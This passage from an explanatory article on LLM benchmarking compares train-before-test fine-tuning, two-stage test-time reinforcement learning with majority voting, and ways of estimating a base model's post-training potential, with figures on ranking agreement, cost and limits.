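| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning increased agreement in every group, but two benchmarks still ranked about 36% of the pairs of 7-billion-parameter models in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement within size groups, because grouping by size removes the main difference between the models. But people often have to choose between models of similar size, and the method helps them less than the overall average suggests. The smallest groups may contain only five models, so their figures are imprecise.

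The single factor may also partly reflect size. In the Yi family, whose models used similar amounts of pretraining computation, the factor explained only 67% of the variance after fine-tuning, and the average tau rose only from 0.25 to 0.30.

Adding solved examples to the prompt gives some of the same benefit. With five examples and no fine-tuning, the average tau between benchmarks was 0.61, more than a third of the way from 0.52 to 0.76. Zhang and colleagues regard examples as a weaker form of the same preparation. Some of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore comes from testing unprepared models with zero-shot prompts.

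### Practising on the test questions without the answers

Many benchmarks have no training set, so models have to be fine-tuned on other data, and the choice of data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A score after fine-tuning therefore depends on the training data as well as the model. Models fine-tuned on the same data might still rank in the same order whichever dataset is used, but this test included only one model.

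Wang and Heckel propose using two stages of reinforcement learning instead. In the first, the model repeatedly answers a single question whose answer is known, and training rewards correct responses. This teaches the model what kind of response the benchmark requires.

The second stage trains the model on the test questions without their answers. The model generates 32 responses to each question, and training treats the most common answer as correct. For example, if 18 of the 32 responses give 42, training rewards those 18.

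The second stage can fail without the first. On a benchmark that asks for a diagnosis from patient records, a small Qwen model trained only by majority vote answered "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. Its accuracy, averaged over the four possible conditions, was 25%.

Wang and Heckel used the full method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had tuned for mathematical reasoning. As released, the tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After every model had gone through both stages, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the tuned ones. They conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

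DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept a consistent lead. Its developers had trained it on reasoning written by a much stronger model. Wang and Heckel think this kind of training can add lasting ability. They capped replies at 3,072 tokens, so the lead might be larger if the model could reason for longer.

The scores before the extra training came from other teams' papers, which may have used different prompts and settings, so the 27-point figure is not a controlled measurement. A 3-billion-parameter Llama base model, for instance, had a published score of 0.6% on MATH500 and scored 40.5% after the two stages. A version tuned by reinforcement learning fell from a published 50.0% to 46.3%. The base model's near-zero score suggests it was failing to give answers in the required form, and the tuned version's drop could come from a difference in settings.

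The result could also mean that the earlier tuning did improve the models' reasoning, but in a way that takes little training to reproduce. The two stages are themselves reinforcement learning on maths problems, much like the training that some of the tuned versions had already received, so a base model may catch up by making the same gains.

Fine-tuning every model first does seem to reduce differences caused by the form of the answer. GSM8K asks for a number and MathQA for an option letter. Across a range of open models, the correlation between scores on the two rose from 0.58 to 0.91 after fine-tuning. The models also didn't simply memorise the questions. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500, accuracy on the other half was almost the same.

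### Potential and as-released performance

A model's as-released performance is how well it does as people receive it, while its potential is how well it does after further training. Someone who opens a chatbot gets only the as-released performance. If a model answers medical questions well because its developer trained it on them, that training is part of what makes it useful, and giving its competitors the same training before comparing them would hide a real difference.

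Zhang and colleagues accept this and present train-before-test as a supplement to ordinary evaluation. In a blog post, *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026), Zhang recommends as-released rankings to people who will use a model without adapting it. Train-before-test suits people who will fine-tune a model, and developers choosing between checkpoints or mixtures of pretraining data.

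The case for measuring potential is strongest for base models, because developers nearly always train them further before release. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open base models with their post-trained versions. The base models' scores on HumanEval had a Spearman correlation of −0.39 with the post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. With ten models, that isn't clearly different from zero, so HumanEval gave no useful guidance. The correlation was 0.83 for a benchmark in which models complete code within a larger project. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between base models' scores on common knowledge benchmarks and their later scores on HealthBench, a medical test.

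Yu and colleagues also found a way to estimate a model's potential without fine-tuning it. They gave each base model the record of a stronger model's successful software repair, up to the edit that first made the tests pass, and measured the probability the base model assigned to that edit. These probabilities predicted the models' ranking after post-training with a correlation of 0.96. Leaving the formatting of tool commands out of the calculation improved the prediction, presumably because a model's unfamiliarity with a format has little to do with whether it can learn to repair software.

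A ranking by potential can also depend on how much training the models get. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on the pretraining of an open 30-billion-parameter model, includes a simple measure of this:

score = b + k × log₁₀(N / N₀)

When two models are fine-tuned on the same amount of data, which one scores higher can depend on that amount. Suppose model A scores 50 at the first measurement and gains 5 points each time the data increases tenfold, while model B scores 46 and gains 10. A leads by 4 points at first, but B leads by 56 to 55 with ten times the data and by 66 to 60 with a hundred times.

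The same project lightly fine-tuned 23 checkpoints of its model and compared their rankings before and after. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.80 for 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for ten later ones. Some of this reordering is probably noise, because the later checkpoints were within about 1.2 points of one another before fine-tuning, and the developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once. They also used different benchmarks before and after.

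### The training has a format too

The train-before-test results don't show that fine-tuning removes format sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues tested every fine-tuned model with zero-shot prompts and did not measure how its score varied across prompt formats. They found that rankings agreed better, which is not evidence that scores vary less.

For instruction-tuned models, the researchers tried prompts with and without a chat template and kept whichever worked better on validation questions, so their procedure includes a small search for the best prompt. They also excluded PAWS, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, because its ranking of the models as released correlated negatively with the rankings from 23 of the other 24 benchmarks. They attribute this to an unusual prompt template. If they are right, the study left out a clear case of a template distorting a ranking, so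 it can't show whether fine-tuning would have corrected it.

Changing the training or test prompt could change which models the comparison favours. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning on zero-shot prompts could make few-shot prompts the worse choice, and the GPT-3.5 chess experiment suggests that a gap between layouts can survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning every model on the same data therefore doesn't guarantee that they are equally prepared. If one model has already seen the chosen format many times and another hasn't, a short training run may not make up the difference.

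Reinforcement learning doesn't avoid this problem, because Wang and Heckel also used one prompt per task. On the maths benchmarks, they prompted models to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. They showed that changing the single labelled example moved accuracy on MATH500 by less than 1 point, but they did not vary the prompt's wording or layout.

### Cost, closed models and larger models

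Fine-tuning every model before evaluation takes much more computation. Zhang and colleagues needed at least 4,392 training runs because they tried three learning rates for each combination of model and benchmark. They argue that testers would need fewer benchmarks, because a ranking on one carries over to others. This is convincing for models of very different sizes, but less so for models of similar size, whose rankings still often differ between benchmarks. In the blog post, Zhang leaves open whether fewer training steps or less data would be enough.

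Reinforcement learning took less time than SFT in Wang and Heckel's one comparison, which used a small Qwen model on GSM8K. Testing the model as released took 19 minutes. With reinforcement learning, the two training stages and the test together took about 6.6 times as long, compared with 32 times for SFT. But the SFT run used the large collection of maths problems from the original work on training on the test task, so a smaller dataset would have narrowed the difference. Majority voting is also a poor fit for programming tasks, because correct programs can differ from one another.

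Some companies make it hard for customers to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is the companies' fault, and that wider use of train-before-test would encourage them to change. They also ask the makers of future benchmarks to supply training data. These changes would help in the long run, but not for someone who has to compare closed models now.

Model size is another limit, since the train-before-test study only covered models up to 14 billion parameters and the earlier work up to 70 billion. A small test on more recent models comes from Yu and colleagues, who gave three base models (Nemotron-3-Nano, Nemotron-3-Super and Qwen-3.5-35B) identical SFT on 16.8 billion tokens. The models scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the same order as their developers' released versions, which scored 38.8%, 60.5% and 69.2%. Equal training would not have changed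 anyone's choice here, though three models would end up in the same order by chance one time in six.
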